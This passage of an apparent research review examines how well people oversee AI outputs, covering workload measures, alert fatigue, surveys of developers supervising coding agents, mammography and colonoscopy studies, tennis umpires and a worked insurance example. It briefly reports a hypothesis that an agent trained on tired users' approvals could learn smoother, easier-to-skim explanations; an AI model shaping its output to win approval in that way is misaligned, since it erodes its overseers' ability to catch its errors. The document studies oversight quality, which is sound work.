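Results are often less clear. *Task-State Governance* (2026) compared a new interface for supervising an AI agent that operates a computer with an ordinary chat interface. Average workload scores, evidently on a longer scale, were 29.82 with the new interface and 39.08 with the chat, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). Of the six individual scales, only physical demand differed significantly (17.97 with the new interface, 30.95 with the chat), although supervising an agent on a screen takes little physical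 work. That difference narrowly misses significance after a simple correction for testing six scales. Participants may have disliked the chat interface and rated it worse on every scale.

People also give self-ratings from memory and compare the task with whatever they are used to. No score marks the start of overload, because the questionnaire does not measure how well they did the work.

*Synthetic TLX* (2026) tested whether AI agents that act out a task can predict how people will rate its workload, which would let designers estimate it before anyone does the task. The agents detected most of the burdens that the researchers had deliberately added but missed some in the email and website tasks, so for now organisations still need to ask their reviewers to rate the workload.

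### Spare attention, pupils, heart rate and workplace records

Researchers can also measure how much attention a task leaves to spare by giving the reviewer a simple second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. A reviewer might respond in 0.4 seconds when doing nothing else, 0.5 seconds while checking short cases and 0.8 seconds while checking long ones. The long cases would then leave the least attention to spare. This method does not rely on people's opinions of their own work, but the tones interrupt the review, so it suits a laboratory better than a court. Some people also neglect one task to keep up with the other.

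Mental effort widens the pupils and tends to raise heart rate, but pupils also respond to light, and heart rate to caffeine, exercise and anxiety. Conklin and colleagues report that combinations of bodily signals have estimated load in the laboratory with more than 90% accuracy. This requires body-worn sensors and eye trackers, which many workplaces would not accept. Even a perfect measure of effort could not distinguish a struggling reviewer from a conscientious one. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, heart and breathing measures did not distinguish programmers who caught a defect from those who missed it.

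Workplace records, such as queue lengths, overtime and cases per hour, are inexpensive to collect and can be gathered without interrupting anyone's work, but they need cleaning. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, used records from Norway's breast screening programme, where reading times ranged from 0 seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes. They treated the zeros as registration errors. They also excluded every reading over ten minutes, assuming that the radiologist had been interrupted or had forgotten to log out. This reduced the mean reading time from 48 to 41 seconds, although it removed only 0.6% of the readings.

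Conklin and colleagues propose estimating a submarine sailor's cognitive load from moment to moment, using data that the submarine already collects. The sailor who operates the combat system may also have to watch security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. More than 15 tracked contacts, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour or a torpedo in the water would each indicate a high load, and running deep would indicate a low one. During busy periods, an AI would handle minor alerts and show the sailor only the riskiest. The system would show more alerts whenever the submarine was connected to outside networks, because an attack is more likely then.

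The researchers acknowledge that, under this plan, sailors who see only what the AI selects may start approving whatever it proposes. They therefore want the system to keep every alert it handled for later audit and to send people some cases for review regardless of load. They present the link between the submarine's data and the quality of review as a hypothesis, and their thresholds still need testing against how well people review.

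These instruments often give different results because they measure different things. The questionnaire measures how the work felt, responses to the tones show how much attention was left over, physiological measures show effort or arousal, and queue records show demand. If a team's queue doubled and its members started approving most cases unread, the queue records would show a heavier load, while the questionnaire and the tones could both show a lighter one.

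### Finding the point of overload

A high score is not yet overload, because people can work hard and do well. Conklin and colleagues even cite research in which a moderate amount of stress improved performance. To show overload, an organisation has to find a point past which reviewers catch fewer errors or become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Suppose it assigns reviewers at random to three daily volumes and plants errors among their cases:

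| Cases a day | NASA-TLX score | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 60 | 12 | 69% | 5% | 2.1 |
| 80 | 14 | 45% | 5% | 1.5 |

The load score rises throughout, but reviewers do almost as well with 60 cases as with 40. Overload begins between 60 and 80 cases, where discrimination drops sharply. An organisation that set its limit by the questionnaire alone might have stopped at 40 cases and hired unnecessary staff.

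The false override rate helps explain why a catch rate falls. If the 80-case group had caught 50% of the errors and wrongly overridden only 1.5% of the correct outputs, its d′ would still be 2.2. These reviewers would recognise errors as well as before but would require stronger evidence before overriding, perhaps because they lack the time that each override takes. In that case, a quicker way to override might solve the problem.

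About 60 planted errors at each case volume would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 70% to 45%. Random assignment of case volumes is essential because managers tend to give the most cases to the fastest reviewers, who may cope with a volume that would overload their colleagues.

Whether supervising AI agents causes overload is still mostly an open question. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but that experiment could not show whether overload was the cause. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) lists a hypothesis for future studies that developers look less closely at approval requests as the number in a session grows.

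### Alert fatigue

Hospitals and computer security teams have faced a similar problem for much longer. In alert fatigue, people respond slowly to alerts, or ignore them, after seeing many that needed no action. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and one in which intensive care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. At those rates, between two and about 50 of the 350 would be genuine. Other studies they cite found that false alarms slowed the response to real events.

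Conklin and colleagues also cite 2023 figures from Vectra AI, a company that sells software for detecting cyberattacks. Security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false. On those numbers, a team can handle about 1,480 alerts a day, and about 760 of the 4,484 are real. A team that could recognise the real alerts would have time for all of them, but one that picked alerts at random would handle only about 250 of them. Better sorting could therefore let a team handle many more real alerts without more staff.

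Much of what people call alert fatigue may be a learned expectation of false alarms rather than tiredness. A nurse who has heard a hundred false alarms from one monitor has good reason to expect another, even when well rested. Conklin and colleagues likewise describe it as rational for security analysts to ignore types of alert that harmless activity explains. But the nurse or analyst then responds the same way to the rare real alarm.

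The cause matters because rest relieves tiredness, but people who have learned that an alarm is usually false need an alarm that is right more often. An organisation can test for tiredness by planting errors at random times and comparing the share missed at the start of a shift with the share missed at the end. If people miss as many when they are fresh, tiredness is not the main cause. The same test would suit programmers, because the approval prompts they see are much like an alarm that is nearly always false.

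### What people who supervise AI tools report

People who supervise AI can report a lighter workload and still find the supervision mentally demanding. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most agreed that agents reduced their workload (83%) and the mental effort that tasks required (72%). Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of the developers reported both a lighter workload and this level of demand from supervision.

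Of the 128 developers who found supervision demanding, 101 (79%) still reported a lighter workload, compared with roughly 90% of the others. These answers are compatible because an agent can halve the hours a task takes while making the remaining hours harder.

The activities developers most often found demanding were making sense of code that was not their own (59%), keeping up with changes in several files, sessions or agents (58%), and working without knowing whether the output was right and complete (57%). Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions, tended to agree more strongly. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22), and the other eight activities showed no significant correlation.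 Causation could also run the other way, since accepting code one does not understand makes later supervision harder.

Developers who reviewed code carefully did not seem to bring the same care to approving agent actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. They may be saving their effort for the code, although approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can also be sensible.

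Wu and colleagues recruited only current users of agents, through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so their sample would miss anyone who had given up on agents because supervising them was exhausting. Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment with early-2025 tools that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up.

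In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States about their use of AI. They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it at some time (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Participants described "a mental fog with difficulty focusing, slower decision-making, and headaches" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

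The survey links this fatigue to oversight in particular. According to Werner's *AI Overuse Can Cause Cognitive Fatigue in Workers*, workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. But AI could help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaced repetitive tasks, according to BCG, the consulting firm where several of the researchers work. So whether an AI tool tires workers may depend on whether it takes over repetitive tasks or gives them more to check.

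*AI Brain Fry*, from the newsletter theworkforward, reports that brain fry "generates" 39% more major errors and raises the share of workers who intend to quit from 25% to 34%. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show that brain fry causes either effect. People in demanding jobs may supervise more AI, make more errors and want to leave for reasons unrelated to AI. Tired people may also remember more of their errors. And because the definition of brain fry names AI as the cause, anyone who reports having it is already attributing it to AI. The survey is good evidence that some people find supervising AI exhausting, but it does not establish how many errors the exhaustion causes.

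### Tedious reading and demanding edits

A three-month field study shows that even a small amount of oversight can tire people. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, researchers followed eight university tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

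The tutors found the time and mental effort manageable but described the work as tiring, boring and tedious. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They could not see whether their comments changed the assistant, and they felt cut off from the students they wanted to help.

In week 9, the researchers added features to the software, such as a filter for choosing which conversations to review, and changed the assistant once in response to the tutors' comments. Tutors liked the filter, but the work still felt repetitive, and their ratings of how tolerable it was dropped somewhat over time. The end of the semester, when tutors had more work of every kind, may explain part of that drop. The study had only eight tutors and no record of how many of the assistant's mistakes they missed, so it cannot link tedium to poor review. But it does suggest that these tutors needed evidence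 that their work mattered, rather than fewer conversations to review.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients by text without giving them medical advice. The system then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician can edit the note and the message, and decides whether to send the message. The researchers used 60 scenarios with actors as patients.

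Overseeing the AI took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text in an earlier study. But oversight took slightly longer when the AI had interviewed the patient than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced physicians had, probably because the AI wrote longer notes. Seven of the overseeing physicians later rated their workload on a modified NASA-TLX and were interviewed about it. They found editing the AI's text mentally demanding, often because a single note had to serve the patient, other clinicians and the billing office.

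The overseeing physicians' edits seldom improved the diagnosis. Independent physicians judged the AI's diagnoses to be better after editing in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. This doesn't prove overload, because nobody compared the same physicians under a lighter load. The overseeing physicians also had no training in this way of working, and the physicians who judged the results may have had different ideas of a good note. The overseeing physicians did consistently correct details that the AI had invented, which the ratings of diagnoses may not capture. Still, an organisation would want to know why skilled people put so much effort into edits that did so little for the diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues call for standardised measurements of the load.

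### Mammography and other experiments on time saved

Surveys and interviews can show how people experience their work, but only an experiment can show what AI changes. In the randomised court experiment by Worledge and colleagues, the AI assistant made law students more accurate and saved them 24% to 34% of their time on each requirement, though the saving was not statistically significant for two of the requirements. AI can therefore shorten a review without making it less accurate, at least for people who check a dozen cases.

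In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (breast X-ray). A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. The AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

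AI-supported mammography screening reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44% in a randomized trial, The ASCO Post reports in *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) gives the final results. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The rate of cancers found between screenings was no worse with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

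Radiologists in the trial did far less reading, and screening missed fewer cancers. This is strong evidence that AI-supported review does not have to cause overload. But the trial changed both how much radiologists read and what they saw on the screen, so it cannot show whether the lighter load improved their judgement.

The 44% cut is in the number of readings, and some readings are much harder than others. In Norway, half of all readings took 25 seconds or less, but the mean was 41 seconds because some took far longer. Hovda and colleagues expect high-risk cases to be more complex and take longer. Suppose a low-risk reading takes half a minute and a high-risk one takes two minutes. A 44% cut means that about 88 of every 100 women, those at low risk, have one reading instead of two. The number of readings falls from 200 to 112, but the total time falls by only 32%, from 136 minutes to 92.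 In this example, the radiologists have less work overall, but the average reading is more demanding and takes 49 seconds instead of 41.

AI may also change how long each reading takes. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study from Germany, radiologists spent less time on mammograms that the AI had marked as normal than on the others. The researchers see this as a better use of radiologists' time, but it could equally be a sign of over-reliance. Only the number of cancers missed among those mammograms can show which it is. In another experiment, described in *ESR Essentials*, AI support raised the share of cancers found from 83% to 86% but left reading times practically unchanged, at 146 and 149 seconds.

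Reading mammograms is only part of a radiologist's job. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if AI replaced one of the two readers for every mammogram in Norway, reading would take 3.3 person-years of work instead of 6.5, but the total workload at the country's breast centres would fall by only 4.5%.

Extra follow-up examinations could easily use up the time that AI saves. Radiologists spend about an hour on each woman they call back, and they called back 3.2% of women in 2024. If that share rose to about 4.9%, the additional examinations would take as much time as the AI had saved. The Swedish trial is somewhat reassuring because AI did not increase the rate of false positives there.

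Shortening a task also doesn't guarantee a lighter workload. AJMC, a health-care publication, quotes Jessie Gommers, lead author of the Swedish trial, as saying that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and might shorten patients' waiting times. But if those tasks are mostly follow-up examinations and difficult diagnoses, radiologists will work the same hours with fewer easy cases. A hospital could test whether this affects their judgement by comparing catch rates on similar cases early and late in the day, before and after it introduces the AI.

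## Whether reviewers improve with experience

Overload can lower a reviewer's catch rate within a day, but practice should raise it over months. Many organisations rely on new reviewers improving as they learn where the AI makes mistakes. It is hard to check whether they do improve, because the AI, the cases and the reviewers' habits all change over those months.

A reviewer has improved if they have become better at telling the AI's wrong outputs from its right ones on cases of equal difficulty. In signal detection theory, this is a rise in discrimination (d′). A change in their threshold for overriding the AI does not count as improvement.

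### Fewer overrides after the AI gets better

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases a month, and during the year the company replaces the AI with a better version:

| | Early month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 80 | 30 |
| Overrides | 100 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 48 | 18 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 52 | 22 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| False override rate | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Override precision | 48% | 45% |
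| d′ | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Overrides fall by 60%, half because there are fewer errors to catch and half because the reviewer raises fewer false alarms. A manager who sees only the number of overrides may suspect complacency, but the reviewer still catches the same share of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides a smaller share of its correct outputs, so by these two measures the drop is not complacency. If the reviewer had merely become more reluctant to override, with d′ still at 1.8, a false override rate of 2.3% would have come with a catch rate of about 44%, or 13 of the 30 errors instead of 18.

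It is less certain that the reviewer has improved. With only thirty errors, the 95% interval for the later catch rate runs from 42% to 75%, and chance could easily produce a rise in d′ of this size. The new AI has probably also changed how hard the outputs are to judge. If its correct outputs are clearer, any reviewer would wrongly override fewer of them. If it no longer makes obvious errors, the remaining ones are harder to spot, and catching 60% of them takes more skill than before.

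### Changes that look like improvement

If a reviewer performing at the early month's level became more willing to override, they might catch 71% of errors instead of 60%. Their false override rate would rise from 5.7% to 10%, and d′ would not change. This shift may be worth making if missed errors do serious harm, but a supervisor could have produced it on the first day by asking for more caution.

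Reviewers can also get faster without getting better at recognising errors. A reviewer who needs three minutes for a case that used to take four, with the same d′, can check a third more cases in a day, which benefits the organisation.

Growing trust in the AI makes people accept more of its outputs, which helps when the outputs are right and hurts when they are wrong. People may not notice how much they defer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent. For each of four analysis decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Each person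 did only one task, so the trial cannot show whether deference grows with experience. It does suggest that reviewers' own reports are a poor measure of whether their judgement has become more independent.

### Keeping the cases, the AI and the people the same

An organisation can compare cases of equal difficulty by using anchor cases, a fixed set of AI outputs with known answers that reviewers judge at intervals. The set needs correct outputs as well as errors, because d′ depends on both. Reviewers may remember the cases, so it is safer to make two sets and have half the team start with each.

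Suppose set A is easier, and in January reviewers catch 65% of its errors and 55% of those in set B. By July everyone has improved by 5 points. The group that moves from A to B drops from 65% to 60%, and the group that moves from B to A rises from 55% to 70%. Averaging the two changes gives the correct gain of 5 points, which neither change gives by itself.

Anchor cases come from one version of the AI. When the company installs a new one, the old cases still show whether reviewers have kept their skills, but not whether they can spot the new version's mistakes. The company then has to add cases from the new version and use both sets for a while.

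Random assignment deals with a different problem. Supervisors tend to give the hardest cases to the most experienced people, which can make those people look worse than beginners. Suppose experienced reviewers catch 60% of hard errors and 80% of easy ones, while beginners catch 50% and 75%. If four fifths of the errors that experienced reviewers see are hard, but only one fifth of those that beginners see, the experienced reviewers' overall catch rate is 64% and the beginners' is 70%. With random assignment, both groups would see about the same mix of errors, and the experienced reviewers would have the higher overall rate because they catch more of both kinds.

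Even then, veterans may do better than beginners because weaker reviewers have left, rather than because anyone has learned. Suppose that in a team of ten, five people catch 70% of errors and five catch 50%, for an average of 60%. If three of the weaker five leave, the average rises to 64% although nobody has improved. The organisation therefore has to compare each reviewer with their own earlier results.

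### Experienced users of Claude Code

Records of what people do can show that their method changed without showing whether their judgement improved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by number of completed sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work from when Claude starts until it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

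Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy. In its account, new users approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the interruptions are some evidence that experienced users are still watching the agent.

But not every interruption catches an error. Claude itself classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. To measure accuracy, Anthropic would need to know which interruptions were justified and how many errors passed without an interruption. A user who interrupts twice as often may be catching more errors or disrupting more work that was going well.

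The change in method could even account for the whole increase. If people interrupted 1% of turns when they approved each action and 21% when they let Claude run, moving from 20% to 40% of sessions without approval would raise the average from 5% to 9%, without anyone changing how they behave in either kind of session. This assumes that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A gap as wide as 1% to 21% seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons too. Anthropic points out that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

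The comparison also covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the report came out in February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. They were also using later versions of Claude by then. Anthropic also found that its own staff intervened less often between August and December, with interventions falling from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The most likely explanation is that the AI got better, since Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

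Anthropic could not repeat the comparison in the same form today. Users who wanted more automation had to choose it then, but the automated check is now the default on most plans, so a beginner who approves nothing by hand may never have changed the settings.

### What reviewers need in order to learn

What reviewers learn from practice depends on which of their mistakes they hear about. In the early month of the example, the reviewer wrongly overrides 52 correct outputs and approves 32 errors. If the company checks only overrides, the reviewer hears only about the 52 and will probably conclude that they should override less. If they hear only complaints about errors they approved, they will probably override more. Either way, their threshold for overriding changes, but they learn little about how wrong outputs differ from right ones. Feedback therefore has to cover approvals as well as overrides.

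Checking approvals takes a lot of work for each error found, because most approvals are correct. A random check of 90 of the reviewer's 900 approvals would find about three errors. Confirming every correct approval can also do harm, since Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case made people even less willing to report rare targets. Planted errors give reviewers more mistakes to learn from, but the organisation should keep them separate from its anchor cases, because a case is no longer a fair test once the reviewer has seen the answer.

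Feedback should also come promptly, while the reviewer remembers why they approved the output. It should show the right answer, because a reviewer who learns only that an approval was wrong has to guess why. For example, if they approved a payment for the wrong amount, seeing it beside the invoice with both amounts marked teaches them what to compare next time.

Airport screeners, who get immediate feedback on planted weapons, raised their scores over four years. Experience made no clear difference among bail judges, who never learn that they detained someone needlessly. This comparison can't prove that feedback is the reason, because the two jobs differ in too many other ways. A company could test this by giving feedback to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing both halves on anchor cases some months later.

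### Tennis umpires under machine correction

Professional tennis umpires receive fast, public and precise feedback on their calls. Tennis reverses the usual roles, because the umpire decides first and the machine corrects. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an umpire's call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, then showed on a large screen where the ball had landed, and its result replaced the call.

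Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, used Hawk-Eye records of where balls landed in 698 men's singles matches. In 109 of them, players could not yet challenge calls, so the researchers could score umpires by the same standard with and without correction.

Once players could challenge, umpires called more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. The researchers suggest that umpires were avoiding the more awkward kind of reversal, in which the machine shows that a ball called out was in. The call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute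 that decision too. When the machine shows that a ball called in was out, the point is normally over.

This looks like a change in threshold. Before players could challenge calls, umpires called in 42.8% of all balls that landed within 20 millimetres of the line. Afterwards, they called in 49.0%. If about half of those balls were in, umpires wrongly called out about 39% of the balls that were in before the change and 35% afterwards. By this rough estimate, their d′, which measures how well they could tell in from out, was 0.9 before and 0.8 afterwards, so it did not improve. Their threshold had favoured calling balls out and became almost neutral.

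Feedback within a match had a similar effect. After the machine reversed an "out" call, umpires became more likely to call later close balls in, and after it reversed an "in" call, they became less likely to do so. They adjusted more after a reversal than after a challenge that upheld the call, which suggests that they were responding to the correction and not just to the attention. A good umpire should learn something from a mistake, but one wrong call on the baseline is little guide to calling the next ball on the sideline. Almog and colleagues also cite a study of baseball's 2026 challenge system, which found that umpires adjusted only briefly after a reversal.

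Umpires may have become slightly more accurate overall. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges than without, but chance could explain the difference. There was no sign that they took less care because the machine could catch their mistakes. Feedback was incomplete even here, since successful challenges corrected only 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls at that distance. The umpires were also trained and working near the limits of human sight, so they may have had less room to improve than someone who reviews contracts.

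Nobody assigned tournaments to the new system at random, and the data identify matches but not individual umpires. When the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the shift between the two kinds of error shrank by about a third, and chance could explain what remained. The data also cannot show whether umpires were learning, avoiding embarrassment or both.

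### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Experience with an AI may also make people worse at doing the task themselves. This matters for oversight because a reviewer often needs the same skill to notice what the AI missed. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

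*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the centres used the tool on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

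Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, but these were rare in both periods.

The detection rate doesn't show what share of patients with an adenoma the doctors identified, because nobody knows how many patients had one. If half of the patients had one in both periods, doctors found one in 57% of those patients before and 45% afterwards. But if the share of patients with an adenoma fell from 50% to 39%, the doctors did equally well in both periods. The patients may well have differed between the periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres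 could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

That increase may also have led the doctors to work faster. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou calls this an important gap. She also finds it unclear whether patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI, and notes that detection was low by American standards even before the tool arrived. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

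If the tool did cause the drop, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passing of time could not explain their result because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning counts against a loss of skill. Habits could change faster, for example if doctors got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less actively on days without them. The researchers suggest that over-reliance left doctors less motivated and less focused. The distinction matters because a change in habit might disappear after a few weeks without the tool, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

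Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

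If doctors had put their attention to better use, examinations with AI should have gone at least as well as those before its introduction. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 22.4% on days without it and 28.4% before it was introduced, though chance could explain the difference from the original rate. A hospital that compared only days with and without AI would see a gain of 2.9 percentage points and miss the 3.1-point drop from the original rate. Van de Sande and colleagues sensibly recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. A hospital should begin the audit before it installs the tool, so that it has the original rate for comparison.

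There is also evidence in the other direction. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal. In a reply to their critics, Budzyń and his co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. Such a trial could randomly choose which clinics get the tool first, and have doctors at all the clinics search recorded examinations with known adenomas before and after the first clinics start using it.

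### Does overseeing AI erode the skills it requires?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a much broader claim about loss of skill. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Catching an agent's mistakes takes knowledge of the task, an understanding of what the agent is doing and a willingness to question it. People keep these abilities by gathering evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems themselves. An agent takes over much of that work, so its overseers practise less and become worse at overseeing it. Beginners may never acquire the skills.

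This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible way for the harm to spread to the AI. If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve explanations that read smoothly, training could make the agent's explanations smoother and easier to skim. Its users would then look even less closely.

The first step of the argument, that knowledge of the underlying work helps, is well supported. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did. The evidence that oversight destroys such knowledge is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and an experiment that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Those people were not looking for errors, and brain connectivity does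 not measure the share of errors people catch. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because it measured performance, but its doctors were using a tool in their own work, and the cause of the drop is uncertain.

Some evidence points to learning instead. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second. They may have become familiar with the format of the experiment as well as with the agent's mistakes, and a gain within one experiment doesn't show what happens after a year. The airport screeners improved over a much longer period, but some of their gains may have come from recognising the images, and they had regular feedback that most people who supervise AI agents lack. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session and might reverse after a night's rest, so it may not support Mitchell and colleagues.

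To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent requires the user to follow a plan with many steps and authorise its actions. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This second point is stronger, because a reviewer who has learned one version's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next. It suggests that learning may not keep up, but does not show that overseeing an agent makes people worse at it. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that people lose or stop using abilities their work no longer exercises, and can improve at those it does exercise if they get feedback.

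To detect declining oversight, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, which they take as a possible sign of acquiescence. In the example at the start of this section, that signal would give a false alarm, because overrides fell by 60% while the catch rate held steady. Their proposal to plant known errors is more reliable. When a reviewer misses planted errors, they suggest that the organisation respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

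They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, much as van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of practice with the tool switched off. This takes time, and on real cases it may deprive someone of the AI's help, so an organisation should test whether the practice works. It could randomly choose half of its reviewers to spend one day a month working without AI, using past cases with known answers if live ones are too risky. After six months, it could test both halves on anchor cases, once with the AI's output and once without, and compare their scores. If the reviewers who practised did better only without the AI's output, the practice would have preserved a skill they need when the AI fails or is unavailable, but would not have made them better at reviewing the AI's work.

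## Using the four measures together to judge a review process

Suppose an insurer uses an AI to decide 10,000 travel claims a month, 9,600 small and 400 large. The AI is wrong on 5% of small claims and 5% of large ones. An error costs €40 in a small claim and €2,000 in a large one. Reviewers see every decision before it takes effect and have 200 hours a month for the work. When they override a decision, a senior colleague settles the claim correctly, at a cost of €10.

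A manager who looks at the measures one at a time finds little to worry about:

| Measure | Reading | Interpretation by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention accuracy | 36 of 40 overrides were right, a precision of 90% | Excellent judgement |
| Attention allocation | 92% of time goes to small claims | Reasonable, since 96% of claims are small |
| Learning | On anchor cases, d′ was 2.3 in January and 2.3 in July | Steady skill |
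| Cognitive load | NASA-TLX score of 5 out of 21 | A comfortable workload |

An audit of the whole month then finds 500 AI errors. The reviewers caught 36 of them, or 7%, and only one of those 36 was in a large claim.

The same people catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs on the anchor cases, which they judge without time pressure. They are skilled but hardly use that skill in daily work. A proper check takes 3 minutes for a small claim and 15 for a large one, so checking everything properly would take 580 hours. Reviewers actually spend an average of 69 seconds on a small claim and 144 seconds on a large one. Their reported load is low because they have stopped trying to read the files.

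The figures also separate shallow reading from badly directed attention. With 200 hours, the best plan is to check all 400 large claims and 2,000 small ones, which would prevent €26,400 of loss. If the reviewers had divided their time as they did but read properly, they would have checked 64 large claims and 3,680 small ones and prevented about €8,260. Their allocation efficiency is therefore 0.31. They actually prevented €3,400, which is 41% of what proper reading would have achieved. Because of the two faults together, the team prevented only 13% of the loss it could have prevented.

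If the insurer adopts the best plan, reviewers will catch about 72 errors and override about 46 correct decisions. Precision will drop from 90% to 61%, so a manager who watches only precision will think the change has failed.

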